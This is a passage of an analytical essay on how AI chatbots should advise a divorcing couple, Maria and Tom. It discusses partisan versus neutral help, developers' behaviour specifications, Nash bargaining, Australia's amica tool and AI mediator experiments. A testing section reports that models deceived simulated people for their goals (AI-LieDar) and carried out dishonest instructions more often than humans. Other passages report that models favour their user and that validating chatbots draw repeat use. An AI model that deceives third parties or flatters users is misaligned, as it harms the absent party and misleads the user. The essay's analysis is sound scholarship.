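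The assistant still doesn't have to be neutral. Maria needs an excuse only for acts that would otherwise be wrong, and there is nothing wrong with asking for $216,000 or getting advice on how to ask for it. But it would be wrong to lie about what the school counsellor recommended or to use Tom's shame about his debts to make him sign. Without a judge or an able opponent, an assistant has no good excuse for helping with either.

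Silence is harder to judge. Suppose Tom is about to give up any claim to Maria's pension because he thinks it belongs only to her. At a trial, Maria's lawyer could stay silent, because Tom's lawyer ought to catch the mistake. If the couple are negotiating without lawyers, probably nobody will catch it. An assistant can tell Maria that Tom may have a claim, that she has a moral reason to mention it, and that he might later challenge an agreement he signed without understanding it. If the assistant drafted a message assuring Tom that he had no claim, it would be helping Maria deceive him.

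### Unverified stories and millions of users

A lawyer who learns that Maria is lying can withdraw, but her chatbot has only her side of the story and may never detect the lie. Any account of a marriage might be false, so a chatbot that refused to help whenever that was possible could help nobody.

A better approach is to give help that is more useful if the user's story is true. If Maria says that Tom forgets to collect their daughter, the assistant can suggest listing the dates and finding the school's emails. That helps a parent who has the emails much more than one who made up the story, whereas a polished statement that Tom is neglectful would help both equally.

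Scale is another difference. If one lawyer is too aggressive, the harm affects only that lawyer's cases. Suppose a million separating couples used the same chatbot, and its tone sent one couple in a hundred to trial instead of settlement. At Maria and Tom's combined cost of $40,000, the 10,000 extra trials would cost $400 million. A small improvement, such as asking each parent what the other might prefer to trade, could do good on the same scale.

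A developer therefore has to ask what happens if the assistant treats everyone who sends the same request alike. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, recommends this exercise. Some parents who ask for help winning sole custody are escaping violence, some are angry after a bad weekend, and some want to punish a former partner. Refusing them all would fail the parents escaping violence, but writing whatever they ask for would help those who want to punish a former partner.

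Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* also compares fixed rules with case-by-case judgment. It says rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test but can produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a rule against helping anyone seek sole custody would be easy to test but would fail a parent with a violent partner. A model using judgment could take her situation into account, but its help would depend on how well she described it, so two parents with the same facts might get different help because one writes better.

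### When one model advises both spouses

Tom may eventually open the same chatbot. The American Bar Association's rules generally bar a lawyer from representing two clients with directly opposed interests unless both agree, and even then the lawyer can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit. Colleagues in the same firm usually face the same restriction. A lawyer who represented both sides would know both clients' secrets and might hold back on one client's case to please the other.

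Neither problem has to arise with a chatbot. If nothing passes between the two conversations, the assistant advising Maria doesn't know what Tom would accept. It also has no record of helping Tom, so it can't go easy on him for that reason. In this respect, Maria and Tom are like two people who buy the same book on negotiation.

Unlike a book, however, a chatbot reads and answers Maria's messages, and her conversation and Tom's can affect each other even though they are separate. Because the same system advises both of them, Tom may be able to work out what it told Maria. Suppose the chatbot follows the rule used by ACE, the negotiation coach, and tells Maria to answer Tom's $185,000 with $235,000. If Tom asks the chatbot how it chooses a counteroffer, he can work out that her target is probably the midpoint, $210,000. He could also pretend to be Maria and ask what to demand. Her own lawyer's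 strategy would be much harder to reproduce.

The chatbot may also make the same mistake in both conversations. If it wrongly tells both spouses that a judge would give Maria 60%, they will probably settle on about $240,000 for Maria, and Tom will lose $40,000 compared with an equal split. Neither has a reason to object, because both got the same advice. A lawyer for Tom might have caught the error.

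The developer's interests matter too, because it may earn money from both spouses and may earn more if they keep coming back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that validated them. So the main conflict of interest may be between the company and both users, rather than between Maria and Tom. An assistant that made each of them feel wronged would be disloyal to both, even if it never revealed their secrets.

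A developer could try to prevent bad settlements by quietly steering both spouses towards the same compromise. It would then be acting as a mediator without their consent, while each of them believed the assistant was on their side. (They could agree openly to use one assistant together, which is a different arrangement.)

The separation can also fail in practice. If Maria and Tom still share an account from before they split up, its memory may contain her plans when he asks the assistant a question. OpenAI wants its models to keep private information out of messages to others. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the company's example, in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant and it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The same principle should keep Maria's lowest acceptable figure out of a draft to Tom, but it can't help much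 if Tom is logged in as Maria.

### Four answers to the custody request

Each position below leads to a different response to Maria's request.

| Position | How the assistant helps Maria | What it does about Tom's good points |
|---|---|---|
| Full partisan | Builds the strongest lawful case and advises on timing and pressure | Leaves them out and prepares her to play them down |
| Partisan bound by honesty and care | Tells her how likely she is to succeed, helps her state true concerns and suggests smaller requests that might solve the problem | Warns her that they will matter and refuses to help her deny them |
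| Neutral informer | Explains how courts decide custody and what each parent would have to show | Lists them as facts in his favour |
| Help adjusted to power | Helps her fully if she seems weaker than Tom, and otherwise mainly informs her | Stresses them more if she seems the stronger parent |

One argument for a fully partisan assistant is that rich spouses can already hire aggressive lawyers, so a more restrained chatbot might leave poorer people with second-rate help. But a lawyer faces an opponent, answers to a judge and must follow professional rules, and usually none of this applies to Maria's chatbot. A defender could reply that the law already forbids fraud and threats, and that Tom can use the same chatbot. That protects him only if he discovers the lie or learns about the chatbot before he signs.

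Full partisanship may not even serve Maria well. Judges consider how well parents cooperate, and she has eleven years of handovers ahead of her, so a skilled partisan might tell her to ask for a firm collection schedule instead of sole custody. But a full partisan would still recommend cruelty when it would help her.

**The bound partisan.** "Care for others" is vague, and a company could use it to impose its own morality. Maria might also get weaker help without knowing it. The assistant can reduce this danger by refusing only specific acts, such as inventing a counsellor's opinion, and by telling her when it refuses. Some family lawyers already accept such limits. In its guidelines, *Bounds of Advocacy*, the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers tells lawyers not to let a client contest custody for financial leverage or out of vindictiveness. Tom can still lose money to honest, considerate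 advocacy, but he can check what Maria tells him and refuse her offers.

**The neutral informer.** Even neutral information helps only the person who asked for it, and it helps people more if they can turn it into a letter or a court form. In Greiner and colleagues' divorce experiment, written information and someone to call weren't enough for most people. But neutral information does less damage than advocacy if Maria's story is false. She also needs it when she asks how a judge would rule, and an assistant can give her a neutral forecast and still help her write to Tom.

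**Adjusting help to each party's power** deals most directly with unfairness, but the assistant usually can't tell who is weaker. It hears one account, which may come from a controlling spouse, and power can shift from one issue to the next. If people learned that weaker parties got better help, more of them would claim to be weak.

Sometimes the imbalance is obvious, though. Leanne's dispute is with a company that has 900 staff, and a user may mention that her husband reads her phone. The assistant can then offer extra help, such as the number of a free legal service, without giving anyone else less than usual. Mistakes do less damage that way, because someone who seems strong but isn't still gets ordinary help. But if Maria and Tom are roughly equal, or if their real imbalance is hidden, this approach gives the assistant little guidance.

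Of the four, the bound partisan depends least on facts the assistant can't know. It only has to recognise lies and cruelty in the messages Maria asks it to write, which is easier than deciding whether she or Tom is weaker, or who deserves to win. It will still miss a lie if only Maria knows the truth.

### The child's interest

A rule that the assistant must consider Tom's interests doesn't protect the daughter, because her interests differ from his. If Tom were dangerous, losing custody could be bad for him and good for her. Being fair to both parents isn't enough either, because a schedule that suits them can still be bad for her.

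In many custody disputes, nobody speaks only for the child. *Bounds of Advocacy* asks a parent's lawyer to consider the child's welfare, but the lawyer still works for the parent. A chatbot has even less information about the child, because it can't meet her, ask her teacher how she is doing or see her come back from the other parent's home.

The assistant can, however, ask Maria how her daughter sleeps after a weekend with her father, what the girl has said about it, and whether she has missed anything at school. The answers could show that Maria's complaint is about Tom's lateness and that a neighbour could collect the girl from school. They could also reveal a danger that Maria had been playing down. In an emergency, the assistant should direct Maria to people who can protect the child, whatever it thinks of her wider case.

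Parents can object that they know their child better than any company does, and that a chatbot shouldn't push its maker's theory of childhood. An assistant that told every parent equal time is best would be wrong for many families, and the mistake would spread quickly. So the assistant should raise questions about the particular child instead of recommending the same schedule to everyone. Maria can ignore those questions when she decides what to ask for. But the assistant shouldn't help her make the girl spy on her father or rehearse what to tell a judge, because that would harm the girl directly.

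### What developers' rules say about other people

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, treats alignment (whether a system acts on the right values) as a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. On this view, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them over another. It could favour users over society by helping them dominate other people, or society over users by restricting their freedom too much for a collective goal.

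Under this framework, a chatbot should neither help Maria threaten Tom nor refuse to discuss custody. But Tom is one person, and "society" is too broad a category to settle what Maria's assistant owes him. For example, if Maria gets an extra $5,000 by bargaining honestly, the framework doesn't show whether that favours her unduly.

Anthropic addresses the other party more directly. Its constitution uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude acts on, namely Anthropic, businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Tom isn't one of them. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. The constitution also lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of good professional work. This is close to the bound partisan's position.

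The negotiation example fits a delegate better than a coach, because a coach never speaks to Tom. Anthropic applies Claude's strict honesty rules to Claude's own sincere statements. A message Claude drafts for Maria is her statement, so whether Claude should help with a misleading one depends mainly on the harm it could do. A false claim about the school counsellor could reduce Tom's time with his daughter, which is a strong reason to refuse. It is less clear whether Claude should refuse to help Maria bluff about the lowest sum she would accept.

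Users get more protection than third parties. The forum post *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* restates parts of the constitution, including its rule against manipulating users against their interests, for instance by creating false urgency. Businesses may limit what Claude does but may not turn it against its users. If Leanne's employer gave its staff an assistant built on Claude, the employer could stop it from discussing employment law but could not direct it to talk her out of a valid complaint. Tom would get this protection only in his own conversations with Claude.

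OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five current values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already included the goal of preventing serious harm to "users or others", but the new section on care covers more than serious harm. It recognises that the model's work affects people who appear in it or rely on it, and asks the model to follow the social and professional norms of the situation, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a report by a Japanese news site. Tom is one of the people affected, since he appears in nearly everything Maria writes.

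OpenAI also requires "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This may not help Tom. If Maria asks for a message that gets her every weekend, his loss of those weekends is the purpose, not a side effect. The permission also comes from Maria, although Tom bears the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can now override this principle, which they previously could not. OpenAI's firm limits still apply, including those on illegal acts.

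Maria's wording may decide whether she gets advocacy or a balanced answer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the model also shouldn't infer that a user wants a particular viewpoint just because the user would like to hear it. So "Would sole custody be fair?" should get an objective answer, while "Make the best case for sole custody" may get a one-sided argument. If Maria mistakes that argument for a prediction, she could turn down a reasonable schedule.

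The new Spec also deals with choices people may regret, and Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who may later regret an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. If Maria asks at midnight for sole custody, the assistant could ask whether she would still want it if Tom never missed another collection. If she says yes, OpenAI's approach leaves the decision to her.

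Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A custody dispute is a difficult case when the assistant hears one unverified account and nothing from the child, and general advice to act with care doesn't settle most of what the assistant should do.

### How assistants behave in tests

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI makes a similar admission about its models and the Spec. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, tended to favour the user in Christian and Mazor's experiment.

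Tests of whether a model will deceive someone on its user's behalf are closer to Tom's problem. In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents goals that conflicted with telling the truth and had them talk to simulated people. Every model was truthful less than half the time, and some still lied when told to be honest. The agents did the talking themselves instead of coaching a user, and the models are now old, so the rate of deception for a current coach could be very different.

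People may also restrain each other in a way that software doesn't. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants delegated tasks where cheating paid. Language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human helpers did. The most effective remedy was adding a specific ban on cheating in that task to the user's instructions. Maria is unlikely to add such a ban to her own request, so the developer would have to build it in. Cheating was obvious in the experiments, which used die rolls and a tax game, but a chatbot often can't tell whether what Maria writes about Tom is true.

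No published study appears to have tested how current models treat the absent parent in a custody request like Maria's. Researchers could adapt Yang and colleagues' paired stories, which tell one conflict from each person's point of view. Each parent would ask for help, include a fact that favours the other parent, and then request a message that denies that fact. The researchers could record how often the model refuses and whether it mentions the child before either parent does.

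## Could both parties be given equal or shared help?

Tom could be protected in ways that don't depend on how Maria's assistant treats him. A court or a charity could offer him an assistant of his own. Maria could tell him that she uses one, so that he knows to look for his own, or they could share one.

### The same help for both

Tom could use a free chatbot, but he hasn't thought of it. A family court could change that by printing a link to a free assistant on the papers that start a divorce, which both spouses see. But the link would come too late if Maria and Tom reached a deal before either filed.

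A link to a chatbot may also help Tom less than it seems to. Sharp and colleagues point out that access to a language model doesn't give someone a working agent, because the software that lets a model act on records and forms is complex and only a few companies make it.

Some of that software isn't for sale to people like Tom. LEAP's *Family Law* advertises an AI paralegal and a program that combines all of a client's bank statements into one searchable record. LEAP supports more than 4,000 Australian family lawyers, but its products aren't for people who represent themselves. If Maria hired one of those lawyers, a free chatbot wouldn't put Tom on equal terms with her.

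A public scheme could still set a minimum level of help. Maria could pay for something better, but the scheme could shrink her advantage. In the earlier example of unequal chatbots, she got $220,000 and Tom got $180,000. If a free public assistant could move $25,000 towards Tom instead of $10,000, she would get $205,000 and he would get $195,000. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to keep charging more for stronger reasoning and faster answers, but they think a basic version may be good enough where extra ability adds little. A basic version is probably good enough to explain how a state divides pensions, but probably not to trace money through ten years of bank statements.

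The most encouraging evidence for equal help comes from Rana's simulated business deals, in which buyers and sellers gained almost equally when both had AI. But Rana's executives had been trained to use it, and in Greiner and colleagues' divorce experiment, most people given self-help materials and a phone line didn't get through the process. A free assistant would probably need to come with human support, such as a court help desk, for anyone who gets stuck.

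### Telling the other party

If Maria told Tom she was using a chatbot, he would know to get help of his own, and he could ask where her forecast of the ruling came from. She wouldn't have to show him her prompts, just as he wouldn't have to show her his lawyer's letters.

Tom's reaction is hard to predict. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examines accounts of people who used AI to write to their romantic partners. Many hadn't told their partner, and when they did, some partners were reassured that the writer had put so much effort into the wording, while others felt betrayed. Some couples had been open about it from the start. These accounts involved romances and break-ups without property to divide, but Tom would probably take the news better in the first week than in the sixth month.

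Disclosure could also cost Maria money. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which people were less trusting, cooperative and fair once they knew the other player was a language model. Maria is a person with a coach, so the effect might be smaller or absent. Or disclosure could instead leave the person she tells worse off, as it tended to for women in Bahmani's experiments.

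A duty to disclose AI help would be most dangerous for the people who most need it. A frightened wife who had to tell her husband that an AI system was helping her plan a divorce would reveal that she was planning one. If Leanne, the garden-centre employee, had to disclose her use of AI, she would give her employer a reason to take her complaint less seriously. The company already has lawyers, so the disclosure would give it no protection that it lacks.

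Pattison and colleagues propose a transparency rule for AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The agent should identify its purpose and the person it acts for, and the website should disclose how it treats agents. By the same reasoning, an agent that wrote to Tom directly should tell him it works for Maria. The rule is a poor fit for coaching, because a coach never contacts Tom.

A general notice would avoid most of these drawbacks. The court papers with the link could also warn each spouse that the other may be using AI. Tom would then know to get help, and nobody would have to reveal anything. The notice would work even if Maria would have lied when asked. Tom still wouldn't know which of her figures came from a chatbot, so there would still be a case for the Civil Mediation Council's narrower rule that anyone who cites an AI prediction must identify it as one.

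### What would a neutral formula divide?

If Maria and Tom shared one assistant, it would need a way to choose among all the deals that both prefer to a trial. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is the benefit each person gets from the agreement, and *d* is what each would have without one (the value of their outside option). Each bracket is therefore what one person gains by agreeing.

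Suppose two people are dividing 100 and neither gets anything without a deal. An equal split makes the product of their gains 50 × 50 = 2,500, and every other split gives less (60 × 40 is 2,400, for example). Now suppose the first person can get 40 without a deal. An equal split leaves that person only 10 better off, so the product is 10 × 50 = 500. A split of 70 and 30 gives the highest possible product, 30 × 30 = 900. When money is all that matters, the formula gives each person what they could get without a deal, plus half of whatever is left.

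Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both people. It treats two people in identical positions identically. Its choice doesn't change if either person measures their benefit in different units, or if a deal it wouldn't have picked is removed. None of the conditions concerns how someone got the better outside option.

The table applies the formula to three versions of Maria and Tom's case, with amounts in thousands of dollars. In each version, a judge would be expected to divide the property equally.

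| Situation | Maria without a deal | Tom without a deal | Maria's share | Tom's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial would cost each of them $20,000 | 180 | 180 | 200 | 200 |
| Maria also fears a bad ruling and can't afford to wait | 160 | 180 | 190 | 210 |
| Maria can threaten Tom with fifty motions that would cost him $30,000 to answer | 180 | 150 | 215 | 185 |

Tom gains $10,000 in the second row because Maria is short of money and afraid, and Maria gains $15,000 in the third because she can harass him. The formula is neutral in that swapping their positions would swap their gains, but those gains still reflect the power each person already had.

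Need can lower a person's share even when neither party has an outside option. Suppose 100 is again at stake and the first dollars matter most to Maria, with each extra dollar mattering less, so that her benefit is the square root of her share, *x*. Tom values every dollar equally. The formula then maximizes √*x* × (100 − *x*), which gives her about 33 and him about 67. An equal split would raise her benefit by about 22% but cut his by 25%, so the product would be lower.

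The designer of a shared tool could set each party's outside option to the probable court award minus ordinary costs, and ignore threats and impatience. All three rows would then come out at $200,000. But using the tool is voluntary. In the third row, Maria could expect $215,000 by bargaining without it, so she has no selfish reason to accept $200,000.

The formula does lead to trades that benefit both Maria and Tom. If the deal includes the swap of weekends for weekday evenings, worth $12,000 to Maria and $10,000 to Tom, the formula gives her $199,000 in cash and him $201,000. Each ends up $31,000 better off than after a trial, compared with $20,000 without the swap.

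To work out a settlement, a shared tool needs information about what each party wants and would accept, and both have reasons to give false answers. If Maria falsely claims that a trial would leave her with $200,000, the tool will award her $210,000. She could also ask her private chatbot what to tell the shared one.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a partial solution, an algorithm in which each person states only which way they would most like to change the current proposal, never how much they value it. Exaggerating how strongly they feel doesn't change the result, as long as their ranking of the possible deals stays the same. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the process ends at a proposal that no small change would improve for both. But Maria could still lie about which change she wants, and a wife who doesn't know she can claim her husband's pension won't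 ask for it.

### Australia's shared divorce tool

The best-established shared tool is amica, an online service for separating couples that Australia's legal aid bodies launched in June 2020 with government funding. It estimates a fair split of their assets. According to Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets*, its suggestions reflect the couple's circumstances, how courts generally handle such disputes and what similar couples commonly agree.

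The method a tool uses to suggest a split makes a large difference to a poorer spouse. An Australian court can award a larger share to someone who earns less or cares for the children, as the Australian company Adieu explains to its users, and amica considers earnings, among other facts. Need can therefore raise a spouse's suggested share, whereas under the Nash formula it tends to lower that share. Other couples' agreements are a less reliable guide. If wives in those couples often gave up pensions to end a dispute quickly, a tool that learned from their agreements could recommend that other wives give up theirs.

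One spouse signs up to amica and invites the other, who may decline. They enter their income, assets, debts, the length of the relationship and details about their children. Amica then suggests a percentage for each, which a lawyer checks. Jake Bonnici of the Legal Services Commission of South Australia, which runs the service, says in Dudley-Nicholson's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* that both spouses hear within a couple of days if the figure looks wrong. They can negotiate from the suggestion, but amica limits how far above it either can claim and checks their messages for abusive language. If they agree, amica can draft orders for a court to approve; otherwise, they can take the information to private lawyers.

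The online separation tool amica costs a couple A$297 for a parenting or property agreement and A$990 for draft property orders, with reductions for some people on low incomes, according to Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, in *Low-cost online tool 'amica' assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*. Rowland also says the tool draws on 1,300 scenarios informed by court cases and tested by legal aid lawyers.

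amica describes the figure of 17,000 couples as the number of matters registered, and lists more than 7,000 individual asset divisions and more than 2,000 parenting and property agreements. So only about one registration in eight has led to an agreement through amica. In August 2024, Dudley-Nicholson reported 10,200 matters but only 415 sets of court orders. Some of the couples who made no agreement through amica may have used the suggested split to settle elsewhere, and some may have got back together.

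Amica's makers also say it has saved A$80 million in court costs, at A$20,000 a person. That is 4,000 people, or 2,000 couples, which is about the number of agreements. The makers appear to assume that every couple who reached an agreement would otherwise have spent A$40,000. But amica is for couples who already get along, and many of them might have settled cheaply anyway. None of these figures shows whether the divisions were fair, or whether the weaker spouse did better than they would have with separate help.

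The service still has official support. Services Australia, the government agency that pays benefits, recommended it in May 2026. The service also has a grant under a programme that runs until 2030, according to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica secures funding to continue growth* (2025).

Adieu began with a similar aim but changed its business. Its chatbot, Lumi, helped couples reach agreements, analysed both partners' financial records and could refer them to mediators or lawyers. In *Using artificial intelligence to help sort out divorce*, Sourdin and Li surveyed 37 users, and 76% reported no emotional distress. The survey was small and had no comparison group, and Sourdin received funding from Adieu.

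By 2024, Adieu was selling AI to lawyers instead. Adieu's *Robot paralegals for family law firms* claims that clients need only ten minutes on average to produce their first financial records, and that firms make twice the profit they would if people did the work. It reports about 1,500 completed matters. ALPMA's *Adieu*, an entry in a legal management association's 2024 directory, describes the same product. Faster disclosure can help both spouses, since each needs the other's records. But Adieu's customer is now a law firm representing one spouse, so a spouse without a lawyer gets less from the company than Lumi once offered.

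### Experiments with AI mediators

A shared assistant can also mediate by reading what both people write and stepping in. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the buyer. The buyer wanted a refund, each side had posted a bad review of the other, and each could ask for an apology. Some sellers had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

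| Result | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended with someone walking away | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator did calm people down. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before it stepped in to 0.18 just after, while the human mediators' messages made no significant difference. Another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's ratings moderately well for anger but not at all for fear, the emotion that matters most in an abusive relationship.

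When the two sides cared about different things, they also tended to reach more valuable deals with the AI mediator than with a human one, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The mediators could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, information that divorcing spouses might not reveal honestly. Both sides scored zero if either walked away, so neither had a better outside option than the other. The experiment therefore can't show what an AI mediator does when one spouse has less to lose by walking away. The human mediators were beginners, and professionals might have done better.

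An AI system can also support a human mediator, which Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* distinguishes from replacing one. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a real dispute between a landlord and a tenant in which the mediator, Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose. It suggested $275,000, which Sankary thought was more than the tenant would pay. Sankary didn't reveal the figure but asked both sides whether they would accept it if they couldn't agree on their own. They said yes, went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000.

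The hidden number temporarily replaced the outside option, so each side had to compare an offer with an unknown figure that might be much worse. This gave both a reason to settle. Maria and Tom could use the same method for the house, but it would be reckless for their daughter's schedule, since they would be agreeing in advance to an arrangement that neither had seen. One success doesn't establish how often the method works, and both sides in that one case had lawyers who could have advised them to refuse.

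A study of romantic couples compared a single AI system that summarized both sides with a pair of bots that each argued for one partner against the other. According to *Two Bots, One Couple*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, people rated the single summary fairer (5.6 against 4.1) and were more motivated to repair the relationship afterwards (5.1 against 4.2). With their own bots, they felt more strongly that they had an ally, but they also felt left out, and one participant described feeling like "a spectator to my own relationship".

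These results suggest that a shared assistant suits people who want to stay on good terms, but the summary is weak evidence. It gives no sample size, and its headline figure is 70% higher motivation to repair the relationship, although the averages differ by only about 21%. The partisan bots also did all the talking, so they acted as delegates rather than coaches. A couple who each had a private coach and then spoke to each other might not have felt left out.

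An older example comes from political discussion. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, collected people's opinions on divisive issues, drafted a group statement and revised it based on their criticisms. TechRadar's *Will LLMs become the ultimate mediators for better and for worse?* reports that participants' views tended to move in the same direction, and that the researchers didn't attribute this to bias in the AI. But nobody in those groups had to give up a house or a weekend with a child. Maria and Tom could agree on what children need and still disagree about who gets Saturday.

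Spouses can consider a shared process equally fair even when it affects them differently. *Getting Divorced Online* (2012), a study of online divorce mediation that predates AI coaching chatbots, found that husbands and wives thought the process equally fair. But the men tended to report spending more money and time, while the women were more concerned about negative emotions and damage to important relationships. An AI assistant that considered only money would miss much of what concerned the women.

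Courts can run shared systems as well. Shack (2022), in *Significant Participation, Agreement Levels Highlight Potential of ODR for Family Cases*, describes a Michigan court's online dispute resolution (ODR) programme for parents who disagree about custody, visits or child support after a court has ruled. A court can offer such a system to both parents, so neither has to trust a tool that the other found.

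### When a couple shouldn't share an assistant

According to amica's *Common questions*, people who may be experiencing family violence shouldn't use the service, and others should use it only if they feel safe sharing information with their former partner. A violent husband could stand behind his wife while she types. The tool's language check might catch an insult in a message, but it can't detect a threat he made in person. The service also excludes couples with complex finances, existing court orders or a case in progress.

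In January 2023 the Legal Services Commission of South Australia launched amica one for people who can't safely share a tool with their partner. It gives one person an estimate of a fair split without involving the other. The commission's *A simpler, smarter way to separate* (2023) recommends it particularly to women experiencing domestic violence. It is free and asks for no identifying details. The user enters her own information and whatever she knows or can guess about her partner's finances. The help is one-sided, but it doesn't coach her to win, and her partner should get the same estimate if he enters the same facts.

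Hidden assets are a problem for any shared tool, because it divides only what the couple enter. Suppose Maria and Tom have $400,000, but Tom leaves out an account containing $40,000 of it. The tool divides the remaining $360,000 equally, so Maria gets $180,000 and Tom ends up with $220,000. A lawyer who checks the suggestion would see a reasonable percentage and no sign of the missing account. If Maria suspects that the account exists, she needs a court to demand the records, because a chatbot has no power to do so.

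A tool can be fair to both parents and still ignore their child. Sourdin and Li warn that AI suggestions about parenting may reflect only the parents' interests, although Australian courts must consider the child's. A shared assistant needs to be set up to ask whether a schedule that both parents find convenient is also good for the child.

The last danger is that one person chooses and sets up the tool. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user whose partner consulted ChatGPT "every time" they disagreed, which caused friction. Whoever types the question decides which facts to include, and Christian and Mazor found that models tend to favour the person they identify as the user. The partner may still have thought of the chatbot as a neutral third person. If Tom pays for the account, he might also add an instruction that Maria never sees, such as "be fair, but remember that I paid the mortgage".

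A shared assistant should show both people its instructions and have each enter their own account before reading the other's. They can also test it by swapping their names and asking again. If either person's share changes when only the names have changed, the tool isn't neutral. The test won't reveal a rule that favours whoever paid the mortgage, because that rule would favour the same person under either name. They need to read the instructions to find that kind of bias.

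In a workplace, the employer usually buys the software. If Leanne's company offered her a "neutral" assistant to settle her grievance, the company would have picked the supplier and approved the assistant's instructions, and it might keep a copy of everything she typed. She would be safer using a tool from a public body like Acas, if one were available, and her own assistant to help her decide whether to accept that tool's suggestions.
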